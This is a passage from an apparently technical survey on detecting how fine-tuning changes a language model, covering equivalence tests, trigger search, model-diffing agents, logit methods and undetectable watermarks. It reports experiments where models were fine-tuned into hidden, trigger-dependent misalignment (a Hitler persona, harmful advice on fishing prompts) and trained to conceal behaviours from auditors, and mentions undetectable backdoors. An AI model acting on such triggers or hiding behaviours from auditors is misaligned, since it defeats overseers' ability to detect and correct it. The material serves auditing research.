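Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any distance above the tolerance, but only if φ learns to make the wealth grow faster than the fee shrinks it, which no φ can do in this example. Their experiments partly avoid the problem by estimating distances from the geometric mean of φ's gains, which is close to what determines the wealth's growth. The tolerances of 0.0038 and 0.0604 are therefore comparable with distances estimated in the same way, but a tester can't read them as shifts in the toxicity or BLEU score.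 The estimates also depend on the amount of data. For two of the three harmful copies of Llama-3 they examined, the estimated distance kept rising until they had used the whole dataset.

The formula in *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (Inouzhe, 2026) removes the blind spot. It subtracts the tolerance ε from each gain *Z* and bets only a fraction λ of the wealth, so each round multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(*Z* − ε). The tolerance then applies to the total variation distance. In the toxicity example, with a tolerance of 0.01 and the best choice of λ, the wealth would reach 20 after roughly 800 prompts. Inouzhe applied the method to hospital patients and activity data, not to language models, and the tester must fix the sample size in advance.

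### Gathering evidence that a change is small

To show that a change is small, the tester has to reject the null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no difference. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). Drug regulators use this kind of test to decide whether a generic medicine works like the original.

Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points of accuracy. The null hypothesis of one test is that the fine-tuned model is worse by 2 points or more, and the null hypothesis of the other is that it is better by 2 points or more. The tester declares the models equivalent within the tolerance only if both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level. As Singh notes, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2 points.

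The tester doesn't have to correct for running two tests. If the models are not equivalent, the true difference lies beyond one of the two limits, so the tester can wrongly declare them equivalent only if the test for that limit falsely rejects. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes the same argument formally, using the fact that two events cannot happen together more often than either one happens.

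Suppose the two models answer the same questions once each. Only the base model is right on 4% of them, and only the fine-tuned model is right on 3.5%, so accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The standard error of this difference is approximately the square root of 0.075/*n* for *n* questions. The table shows what a tester could conclude from the same percentages with different numbers of questions.

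| Questions | p-value of an ordinary test for a difference | 90% interval for the change, in points | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | −3.7 to 2.7 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | −1.9 to 0.9 | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | −0.8 to −0.2 | Yes |

With 200 questions, the ordinary test finds no difference, but the data are still compatible with a loss of more than 3 points. With 20,000 questions, the test detects a real difference, but it is small enough that the models are equivalent within the tolerance.

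The number of questions depends mainly on how many answers switch between right and wrong:

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × (share of answers that switch) / (tolerance)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The 1.28 gives 80% power if the true difference is zero, since each of the two tests can then fail 10% of the time. If 7.5% of answers switch, a tolerance of 2 points requires about 1,600 questions, and a tolerance of 1 point requires four times as many. Singh uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives only about 60% power. For a typical compressed model on the MMLU benchmark, Singh calculates 2,164 questions, while the formula above gives about 3,000. Both figures assume that the two models answer the same questions. According to Singh, treating the models' results as independent samples would more than triple the number of questions needed.

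A tester can also combine this approach with betting. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, classify an update as improved, worsened or negligible. They bet against several hypotheses at once and declare the change negligible only after winning enough against both "better by at least the tolerance" and "worse by at least the tolerance". The wealth in each bet has to reach 40 instead of 20, because two of the hypotheses may both be true. The tester can stop as soon as one of the three verdicts is clear. Another language model predicts which answers are correct, so humans have to check fewer of them.

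These methods work for averages, such as accuracy or mean toxicity. Inouzhe proves that, without further assumptions, no similar method can work for the total variation distance between continuous distributions. A method that gives a valid upper limit with 95% confidence for every pair of distributions must return the maximum possible distance, 1, at least 95% of the time, even when the two distributions are identical. Long answers pose much the same difficulty, as in the earlier example of a prompt with a million equally likely answers. Samples can therefore support the claim that average toxicity changed by less than 0.01, but not the claim that two models produce nearly the same distribution of essays.

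### Equivalence tests on language models

Researchers often claim that two language models are equivalent, but they rarely test whether the difference between them is large enough to matter. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a numerical tolerance stated in advance.

Researchers who use two one-sided tests mostly compare compressed models or separately trained ones, not a base model with its fine-tuned version. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate the output of GPT-4o mini and of a small model trained with reinforcement learning. The 90% interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This excludes zero but lies within the tolerance of 0.25, so the models count as equivalent, though they would not with a tolerance of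 0.2.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they route text through their internal components. Five of 10 pairs were equivalent with a tolerance of 0.02 on the average prediction error, and all 10 were equivalent with a tolerance of 0.03.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies its tolerance of 3 percentage points on the practical ground that it is less than the smallest improvement from switching to a larger model (5.2 points). The verdicts stay the same for any tolerance from 2.6 to 3.1 points. Reporting this range is good practice, but the range is narrow, so the verdicts are fairly fragile.

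### Effect sizes without a scoring function

Some changes are hard to capture in a score such as toxicity. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) measures how much the meaning of a black-box model's answers shifts when somebody changes the prompt or replaces the model. To apply this method to fine-tuning, a tester would sample answers to the same prompt from the base and fine-tuned models and compute an embedding of each answer. The similarity of two embeddings indicates how close the answers are in meaning, so two phrasings of the same medical advice should score as nearly identical.

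The tester measures how similar the base model's answers are to each other and to the fine-tuned model's answers. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, a distance that is zero when the sets have the same distribution. A permutation test, as in model equality testing, gives a p-value.

The effect size is hard to interpret because it can't be negative and random variation pushes it above zero. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. Asking it to act as a doctor gave an effect size of 0.22, which was not statistically significant. Asking it to act as a comedian gave a significant effect size of 0.32. An effect size of about 0.2 may therefore be noise. Before choosing a tolerance on this scale, a tester would need to measure this noise by comparing the base model with itself.

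Rauba and colleagues also compared eight other models with GPT-4. In their conference poster, only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M gave significantly different answers (p = 0.02 for each). Neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, did not differ significantly from GPT-4, which suggests that the test had little power with so few samples. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure. They also found that the p-values and effect sizes depend on the embedding model used.

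### How the verdict depends on the prompts, the score and the tolerance

A fine-tuned model can pass an equivalence test on one set of prompts and fail badly on another. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B with a version fine-tuned for research on ageing. On one benchmark, the two models' accuracies were within 5 points of each other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 6.6% after fine-tuning, and on a third benchmark it rose from 21.7% to 63.1%.

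The result also depends on the scoring program. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. If fine-tuning changes how a model formats its answers, a strict filter could produce a large drop in score with no loss of ability. Random errors in the score are less serious. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, their test needed more prompts but eventually detected the fine-tuning about as often. Changing the tolerance does not help with behaviours that are not scored.

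The choice of tolerance can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Zhou and colleagues evaluated four updates between public models, such as from Llama-3 8B to Llama-3.1 8B, on the benchmark MMLU-Pro. All four count as improvements with a tolerance of 2 points, but as negligible with a tolerance of 10. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) deals with this by testing for equivalence at 3 and 7 points as well as at its main tolerance of 5.

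Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, would drop the fixed tolerance, because testers can rarely justify one objectively. They propose reporting the smallest tolerance that the data support. In the example with 1,000 questions, the tester would report with 95% confidence that accuracy changed by less than about 1.9 points, and each user could decide whether that is acceptable. They cite critics who consider this merely exploratory, because a tolerance chosen from the data always passes its own test. Koobs and Koning reply that a reliable upper limit is more useful for decisions than a yes-or-no result at an arbitrary threshold. This is convincing for a fine-tuned model with many users, because a loss of 1.9 points may be harmless in a chatbot and unacceptable in a medical tool. The tester still has to fix the confidence level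 in advance, or use a betting-based version of the method that allows them to choose it afterwards.

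## Finding differences that appear only in some contexts

An equivalence test covers only the prompts in its set. Fine-tuning can leave almost every answer unchanged and alter a few completely, for example when a prompt mentions fishing or asks for a particular format. The condition under which a changed behaviour appears is called its trigger. To find such a difference, the tester has to send a prompt that meets the condition, notice that the models' answers differ, and work out what the trigger is.

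### How many prompts it takes to meet a trigger

Suppose a share *f* of all prompts contain the trigger. The probability that *n* random prompts all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, this probability must be at most 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

The approximation holds for small *f* because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*.

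| Share of prompts with the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

A test with 25 prompts, such as the model equality tests on Wikipedia passages, has only a 2.5% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a thousand. Sampling ten answers to each prompt does not raise this chance. A tester looking for rare triggers should therefore send as many different prompts as possible, once each.

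When the tester finds nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on how often a difference would appear. If 3,000 random prompts reveal no difference, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one prompt in a thousand would reveal one. This applies only to prompts from the same source. The trigger itself may be more common than that if it changes the answer only some of the time. If a trigger occurs in a share *f* of prompts and changes a share *r* of the answers to them, the tester needs about 3/(*fr*) prompts to find it. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a thousand and changes 10% of the answers takes about 30,000 prompts.

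Long conversations make the search harder because a trigger can depend on several messages together. If it requires one particular topic in the first message and another in the second, and each topic comes up once in a thousand messages, only one conversation in a million contains both. The tester then needs about 3 million conversations, and single prompts can't reveal the difference, however many are tried. Even with a simpler trigger, if the behaviour appears only from the tenth message onwards, 3,000 attempts take 30,000 messages. These triggers resemble the combination locks that make complete tests of finite-state machines so long.

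Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* notes that standard evaluations often miss behaviours that appear only occasionally, and that users then discover them after release.

### Emergent misalignment behind a trigger

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers named emergent misalignment. The effect already depended partly on context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks from training.

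Another 2025 experiment produced a much narrower trigger. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between two marker words. Without this instruction, the fine-tuned model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. With the instruction, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers to "What is your name?", and 11% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Hardly any real prompt contains this formatting instruction, so a tester could send millions of ordinary prompts without seeing the behaviour.

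Fine-tuning can create differences that appear only in some contexts even when nobody plants a trigger on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, and to a version of each question that mentioned the sea or fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time in response to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" and 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. It matched the base model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

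Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat data produced the same pattern. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. An instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text raised this to 25%. When the model was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned when the prompt included the Python instruction. At that rate, even a tester who knows the trigger needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer.

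Some of the triggers were hard to guess. To keep the Hitler persona from spreading, Dubiński and colleagues repeated that training with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In most of the resulting models, the persona almost vanished without the system prompt but appeared in nearly every answer with it. In some models, the persona also appeared with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", or with prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The rates differed widely between training runs, so a trigger that works on one model may fail on another trained on the same data.

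An ordinary two-sample test might well detect changes in these models, since it often detects fine-tuning on unrelated text. But a tester who followed up with the standard safety questions would conclude that the change was harmless. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search all possible triggers, and suggest testing in as many contexts as possible.

### Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts

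The feature tests described earlier require the tester to decide in advance what to measure. A language model can instead read pairs of answers and describe how they differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to do this. GPT-4o read small batches of answers from two models to the same prompts and proposed scales on which the answers differed, such as "formal" to "friendly". Two other language models then judged where each answer fell on each scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and *VibeCheck* counted a pair as tied if the verdict depended on the order.

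Dunlap and colleagues dropped scales on which the judges rarely agreed or the two models barely differed. They then gave GPT-4o the pairs whose two answers the remaining scales failed to distinguish, and asked it for new scales. For Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, a simple classifier using the final scales identified which model wrote which answer with 80% accuracy on new pairs. In a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they found most of the differences that human readers had found, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts.

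Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, developed this into a four-step method and applied it to fine-tuned models. They sent 1,000 prompts from WildChat to both models and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, computes an embedding of each description, and groups similar descriptions into clusters.
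3. A language model summarises each cluster as one hypothesis that someone could check, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the model names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions referred to. It discards the cluster if this model accounts for less than 65% of them.

A language model may describe A as more verbose on some prompts and B as more verbose on others. Because of the placeholder in the second step, these descriptions fall into one cluster, which the fourth step discards if neither model dominates. Without the placeholder, they could form two clusters that each look like a consistent difference.

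Kempf and colleagues then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge model saw the hypothesis and two answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis referred to. It chose the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. The frequency of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers. Its accuracy is the share of those chosen answers that came from the predicted model, so guessing would give 50%.

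One of the models they tested was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice to induce emergent misalignment. The table shows three of the hypotheses about this model. The last column gives a combined score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is equivalent to one that earlier work used.

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
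|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Often makes up facts or details | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |

The combined score ranks the most important difference last because it appears on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). The judge picked the fine-tuned model as giving the worse advice on all 17. If the two models were equally likely to give the worse advice, this would happen about once in 131,000 tries, so the evidence would be strong even after correcting for a hundred hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues recommend reporting frequency and accuracy separately so that rare but consistent differences stand out.

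The hypotheses were right wherever the difference could be measured directly. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the base model. Another hypothesis was that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

An alternative method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a neural network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A separate language model reads the answers, so the tester needs no access to the internals of the models under test. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the alternative tended to describe details of the text. For example, it reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens where the first method reported an increase in tables.

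A fixed set of 1,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a trigger that occurs in three prompts in a thousand. But the clustering step needs several similar descriptions to produce a hypothesis, so a single instance is not enough.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A tester who notices something odd can write further prompts to explore it. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes a language model agent that does this automatically. Each run starts from one of 50 short prompts, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent can then send its own prompts to both models for up to ten turns, getting up to five answers from each model at a time. As in an adaptive distinguishing sequence, each new prompt depends on the earlier answers, but the agent's search is not guaranteed to succeed.

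The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. When it suspects a difference, it should test the hypothesis on other prompts and look for counterexamples. Each run ends with a report that describes the difference and the condition under which it occurs, or states that the agent found none.

In pairs of Gemini models, the agent found differences that appear only under narrow conditions. For example, when asked for stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names. A fixed set of everyday prompts may contain at most one such request, which is too few to reveal the pattern.

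Google DeepMind also ran the agent on pairs of identical models, where every reported difference is a false alarm. It describes the false-alarm rate as generally low, though even 5% per run would mean two or three false alarms in 50 runs.

To check whether the agent finds real differences, the researchers planted some with hidden instructions. They combined seven triggers with three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. Even an irrelevant instruction can change a model's answers, so they inserted the hidden instruction only when another language model confirmed that the prompt contained the trigger. They also told the tested model never to reveal the instruction, since otherwise the agent could ask for it. A finding earned half a point for the right trigger and half for the right behaviour, but only a quarter for a version that was too narrow.

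The agent often found the whole rule. In one case, the model replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent concluded that the model did this for English prompts shorter than about 175 characters, and this answer received full marks. In another case, the agent found that quotation marks in the prompt made the model avoid the letter "e".

The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. Some triggers were also easier for it to come across than others. All 50 starting prompts were in English and four mentioned an animal, but none contained a spelling error. In one run where spelling errors triggered British spelling, the agent instead reported that the two models described their identity differently, which earned no points.

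Comparison with the base model helps most when the change is subtle. Google DeepMind planted less obvious behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code, and ran a nearly identical agent that could see only the changed model. The agent that saw both models scored higher for almost every combination of trigger and behaviour. This makes sense because a two-space indent looks normal until one sees that the base model uses four.

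Agents that see a single model have also had mixed results on fine-tuned models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 56 models to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to admit it. Their agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by ordinary chatting, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used another language model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. That tool sends raw text without the usual chat format, which many commercial endpoints do not allow. The improvement largely disappeared for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

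### When a search finds the wrong difference

Google DeepMind and Kempf and colleagues each tried their own method on a version of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this behaviour. Google DeepMind's agent reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real. Kempf and colleagues also found shorter answers, as well as more repetition and more invented facts.

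Google DeepMind blames the fine-tuned model rather than the agent. In its view, fine-tuning a model to have one unusual behaviour also produces side effects, some of them more noticeable than the intended behaviour. A reader commenting on the post attributes the short answers to the training examples, which were written in a different style from the model's own. The reader suggests instead training the model on answers it wrote itself when instructed that the user was a woman, which should leave fewer side effects.

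The less favourable reading is that the search failed. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the behaviour was there, using questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", and better prompts might have revealed it. They estimated that only 57 of their 1,000 WildChat prompts were suitable for revealing an assumption about the user's gender. Even when they sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. Their judge was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another.

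Both methods correctly showed that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour, but neither found that the model now treats users differently by gender, so whether they succeeded depends on what the tester wanted to know. Google DeepMind's explanation does little to resolve this, because ordinary fine-tuning has side effects too, and a tester cannot tell from the findings which change the developer intended. Each run of Google DeepMind's agent also starts afresh, so many of its 50 runs can end with the same obvious difference. One possible improvement is to give the agent a list of the differences already found and ask for others, much as *VibeCheck* looks for new scales on the pairs that it cannot yet tell apart.

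### Clues in token probabilities

A tester with more than black-box access may find traces of a behaviour without running the input that triggers it. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' logits on ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's and list the *K* tokens with the largest increases. They then count how often each token appears in these lists. They recommend using the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, with *K* = 100.

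Suppose a model learned from its fine-tuning data to add chocolate to recipes. After "The weather today is", both models will continue with words like "sunny". But fine-tuning may have raised the logit of "chocolate" from −6 to −4. That change is too small to affect the text but large enough to put the token on the list. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a token would appear on about 23 of the 30,000 lists by chance, so a token that appears on thousands of them stands out.

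Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI companies score answers during training, and to hide them. One of these beliefs was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". The frequent tokens also varied with the choice of text. With Spanish text, they included colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

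These tokens suggest which subjects to test, but they don't describe a behaviour. Kocher and colleagues could match "math" and "Tech" to beliefs because they had the full list. A tester without the list would still have to write prompts about these subjects and compare the answers, but this is much easier than searching at random.

The method needs both models' logits for every token in the vocabulary, and the models must share a tokenizer. Commercial endpoints that return log-probabilities usually do so for only the 20 most likely tokens or fewer, and the tokens that reveal a difference are often much less likely than those. Kempf and colleagues tried a related method that needs only the top 20. They found the positions where two Gemini models' predictions differed most and compared how each model continued from there. Most of the differences they found concerned formatting, such as whether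 formulas were enclosed in single or double dollar signs.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead uses the probability that each model assigns to every word of an existing text. It combines these probabilities with an embedding of each word in its context, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find groups of similar words that one model predicts better than the other. The groups can be as specific as the word "were" in "if you were". A language model then describes each group. Tjuatja and Neubig used about 80 million words to compare pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with versions trained further for conversation. The further training made the models worse at predicting the text overall but better at predicting some features of dialogue. Because the method only measures how well models predict existing text, it does not show what they would write themselves.

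Logits can also make rare answers more common. In model diff amplification, as Kocher and colleagues describe it, the tester exaggerates the difference between the two models while generating text:

amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − base logit)

Suppose the base model begins an answer with a harmful statement 0.01% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 0.1% of the time. With α = 2, the share of answers that begin this way rises to about 9%. The tester then needs about 32 answers, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful opening. If α is too high, the text stops making sense.

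Access to a model's internals can make the search much easier. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared two agents on 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. One agent could send 50 prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models and compare the answers. It identified at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 39% of the models. The other agent also received information about how fine-tuning had shifted the models' internal activity on the first few tokens of random web text, and it succeeded for 91% with only five prompts.

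Both figures probably overstate how well such agents would do on ordinary fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, most of the traces disappeared and no agent did well on average. Diff Mining worked better on mixed data, even with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. Developers often mix their data like this, and in the experiments on insecure code, mixing also kept the misaligned behaviour from appearing in answers to ordinary questions. Mixing therefore makes a conditional change harder to find in both the model's output and its internals.

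### Confirming a hypothesis on fresh prompts

An agent that searches for differences between two models will usually find some, even if the models are identical. Suppose it asks two identical models for five stories each. For a feature that half of all stories have, such as a female hero, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all five stories from one model have it and none from the other do. If the agent can notice 100 independent features of this kind, it has an 18% chance of finding at least one perfect split. After ten such prompts, the chance is 86%.

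A p-value from those same ten stories would be misleading, because the agent chose the hypothesis to fit them. The tester has to test it on new answers only. If the agent predicts that the first model will again write about women in all five stories and the second in none, identical models would fulfil this prediction only once in 1,024 tries. The betting test for behavioural shifts follows the same principle.

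New answers to the same prompt can show that the models differ on that prompt, but a hypothesis about all stories must be tested on new story prompts. Kempf and colleagues therefore tested the hypotheses on 500 prompts that had played no part in producing them. *BehaviorBox* selects its groups of words and measures the performance gap on the same text, so its results need a further check. Google DeepMind's agent searches for differences and checks them in a single run. The researchers expect that using separate agents for these tasks would substantially reduce false alarms.

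Before collecting new answers, the tester should fix the wording of the hypothesis, the prompts, the number of answers and the scoring rule. Suppose a search has produced ten hypotheses, including that the fine-tuned model uses more British spelling when a prompt mentions an animal. The tester writes 40 new prompts that mention animals and sends each one once to both models. A judge who does not know which model wrote which answer picks the one with more British spelling, or neither. If the judge sees a difference on 15 prompts and picks the fine-tuned model on 13 of them, the one-sided p-value is 0.004. With ten hypotheses and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, so this hypothesis passes. A one-sided test is valid here because the tester fixed the predicted direction beforehand.

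This result confirms the behaviour but not the trigger, because the fine-tuned model may use more British spelling in response to all prompts. To check the trigger, the tester needs a matching set of prompts without animals, as Dubiński and colleagues paired each question about fishing with an ordinary one. If the gap between the models is larger with animals than without, that is evidence for a trigger. The lack of a significant gap on the second set is weaker evidence alone.

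If the hypothesis fails, the tester may revise it, for example by limiting it to prompts about pets. Because the results on the 40 prompts informed the revision, the revised hypothesis needs another fresh set of prompts. It also counts as an eleventh hypothesis when the tester sets the threshold.

To estimate how often users will encounter a difference, the tester can take a random sample of real prompts and count how many contain the trigger, without running either model. Prompts written to reveal the difference cannot provide this estimate. If the trigger is any mention of an animal and 12 of 3,000 prompts contain one, the difference affects about 0.4% of requests, or fewer if the behaviour does not appear every time.

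## What black-box tests cannot rule out

The limits on black-box tests described so far come from a shortage of prompts or samples. Cryptography adds a limit on computation. Two output distributions can differ enormously on a prompt the tester has chosen, yet the tester may be unable to tell them apart with any number of samples because the calculation would take too long.

### Differences that no efficient test can find

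Suppose two programs each print a sequence of 1,000 heads and tails. The first flips a fair coin 1,000 times. The second flips a fair coin only 128 times and computes the other 872 results from those flips and a fixed secret key. The first program can print any of 2^1000 sequences, but the second can print at most 2^128 of them. The total variation distance between their output distributions is therefore at least 1 − 2^−872, which is close to the maximum of 1.

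A pseudorandom function takes a key and an input and returns a number that looks random, although the same key and input always give the same number. If the second program uses one, nobody without the key can tell in any realistic amount of time that its last 872 results are not random.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart. The advantage is the difference between how often the algorithm answers "second" when given a sample from the second distribution and how often it does so when given one from the first. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every such power as the key gets longer. The total variation distance is the best possible advantage from one sample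 with unlimited computing time, so it can be close to 1 while every efficient algorithm's advantage is close to 0.

### A watermark that only the key reveals

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) applies this idea to language models. Its watermark leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random numbers that the software uses to choose between tokens. Some other watermarks make certain tokens more likely, which a two-sample test can detect.

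They write each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary, and choose one bit at a time. Ordinary software can do this by drawing a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and writing a 1 if *u* is no higher than the model's probability of a 1. If that probability is 0.7, a draw of 0.42 gives a 1 and a draw of 0.85 gives a 0. The watermarking software works as follows:

1. It chooses the first bits with real random numbers and tracks how improbable the text has become. Each bit adds −log₂ of its probability to a running total, so a fair coin flip adds 1.
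2. When the total reaches a threshold λ, such as 128, it stores the text so far as *r*.
3. For each later bit *i*, it computes *u* = F(*r*, *i*), where F is a pseudorandom function with a secret key. It then compares *u* with the model's probability as before.

The random beginning keeps the software from reusing the same values of *u*, which would happen if *r* were always the same and would make answers to a repeated prompt match too often. With λ = 128, no beginning has a probability above 2^−128, so even among a billion answers, the chance that any two share a beginning is below 1 in 10^20.

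Someone with the key can recompute *u* for each bit and score it as ln(1/*u*) for a 1 or ln(1/(1 − *u*)) for a 0. Ordinary text averages 1 per bit, while watermarked text averages about 1.69 if both values of each bit are equally likely, because the software writes a 1 only when *u* is low. Over 1,000 such bits, the watermarked total is about 1,690 instead of 1,000. The standard deviation of the total for ordinary text is about 32, so the two are easy to tell apart with the key.

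Christ and colleagues proved that they can construct such a watermark for any language model, and that every efficient algorithm D satisfies:

|Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Watermarked) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here D can send any prompts to two systems, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. The first system is the original model, and the second is either the original again or the watermarked version. D outputs 1 to report a watermark, and negl(λ) is a negligible quantity. A black-box tester comparing a base model with a possibly altered one is in the same position as D.

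The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. This standard cryptographic assumption is true if and only if pseudorandom functions exist. If F returned truly random numbers, the watermarked answers would have almost exactly the original distribution. An efficient test that detected the watermark could therefore also distinguish F from true randomness, which would contradict the assumption.

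Suppose an efficient black-box test certifies identical models as exactly equivalent 95% of the time. It must also certify the original and watermarked models as equivalent about 95% of the time, even though their distributions over long, varied answers barely overlap. So no efficient black-box test can certify exact equivalence in general. To get around this, a tester has to restrict which changes to consider, as testers of finite-state machines do with a fault domain.

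Christ and colleagues proved that a tester with unlimited time could detect the watermark by trying every key. With a 128-bit key, about 1,300 answers from each model would be enough if every answer carried a detectable watermark. But a tester checking a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

Short, predictable answers cannot carry an undetectable watermark. If a prompt has only about 1,000 plausible answers, a tester can count how often each one appears and notice any sizeable shift. The possibility of such watermarks therefore does not undermine tests on one-word answers, but those tests do not rule out a difference in longer answers.

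The watermark is also harmless to users. The survey *SoK* (2024) explains that an undetectable watermark preserves quality under any efficiently computable measure, since otherwise the measure would reveal the watermark. Average toxicity, for example, cannot change noticeably, so a tester can still show that such a score has stayed within a tolerance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves a comparable result for backdoors, which can do harm.

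### Why ordinary fine-tuning is usually easier to detect

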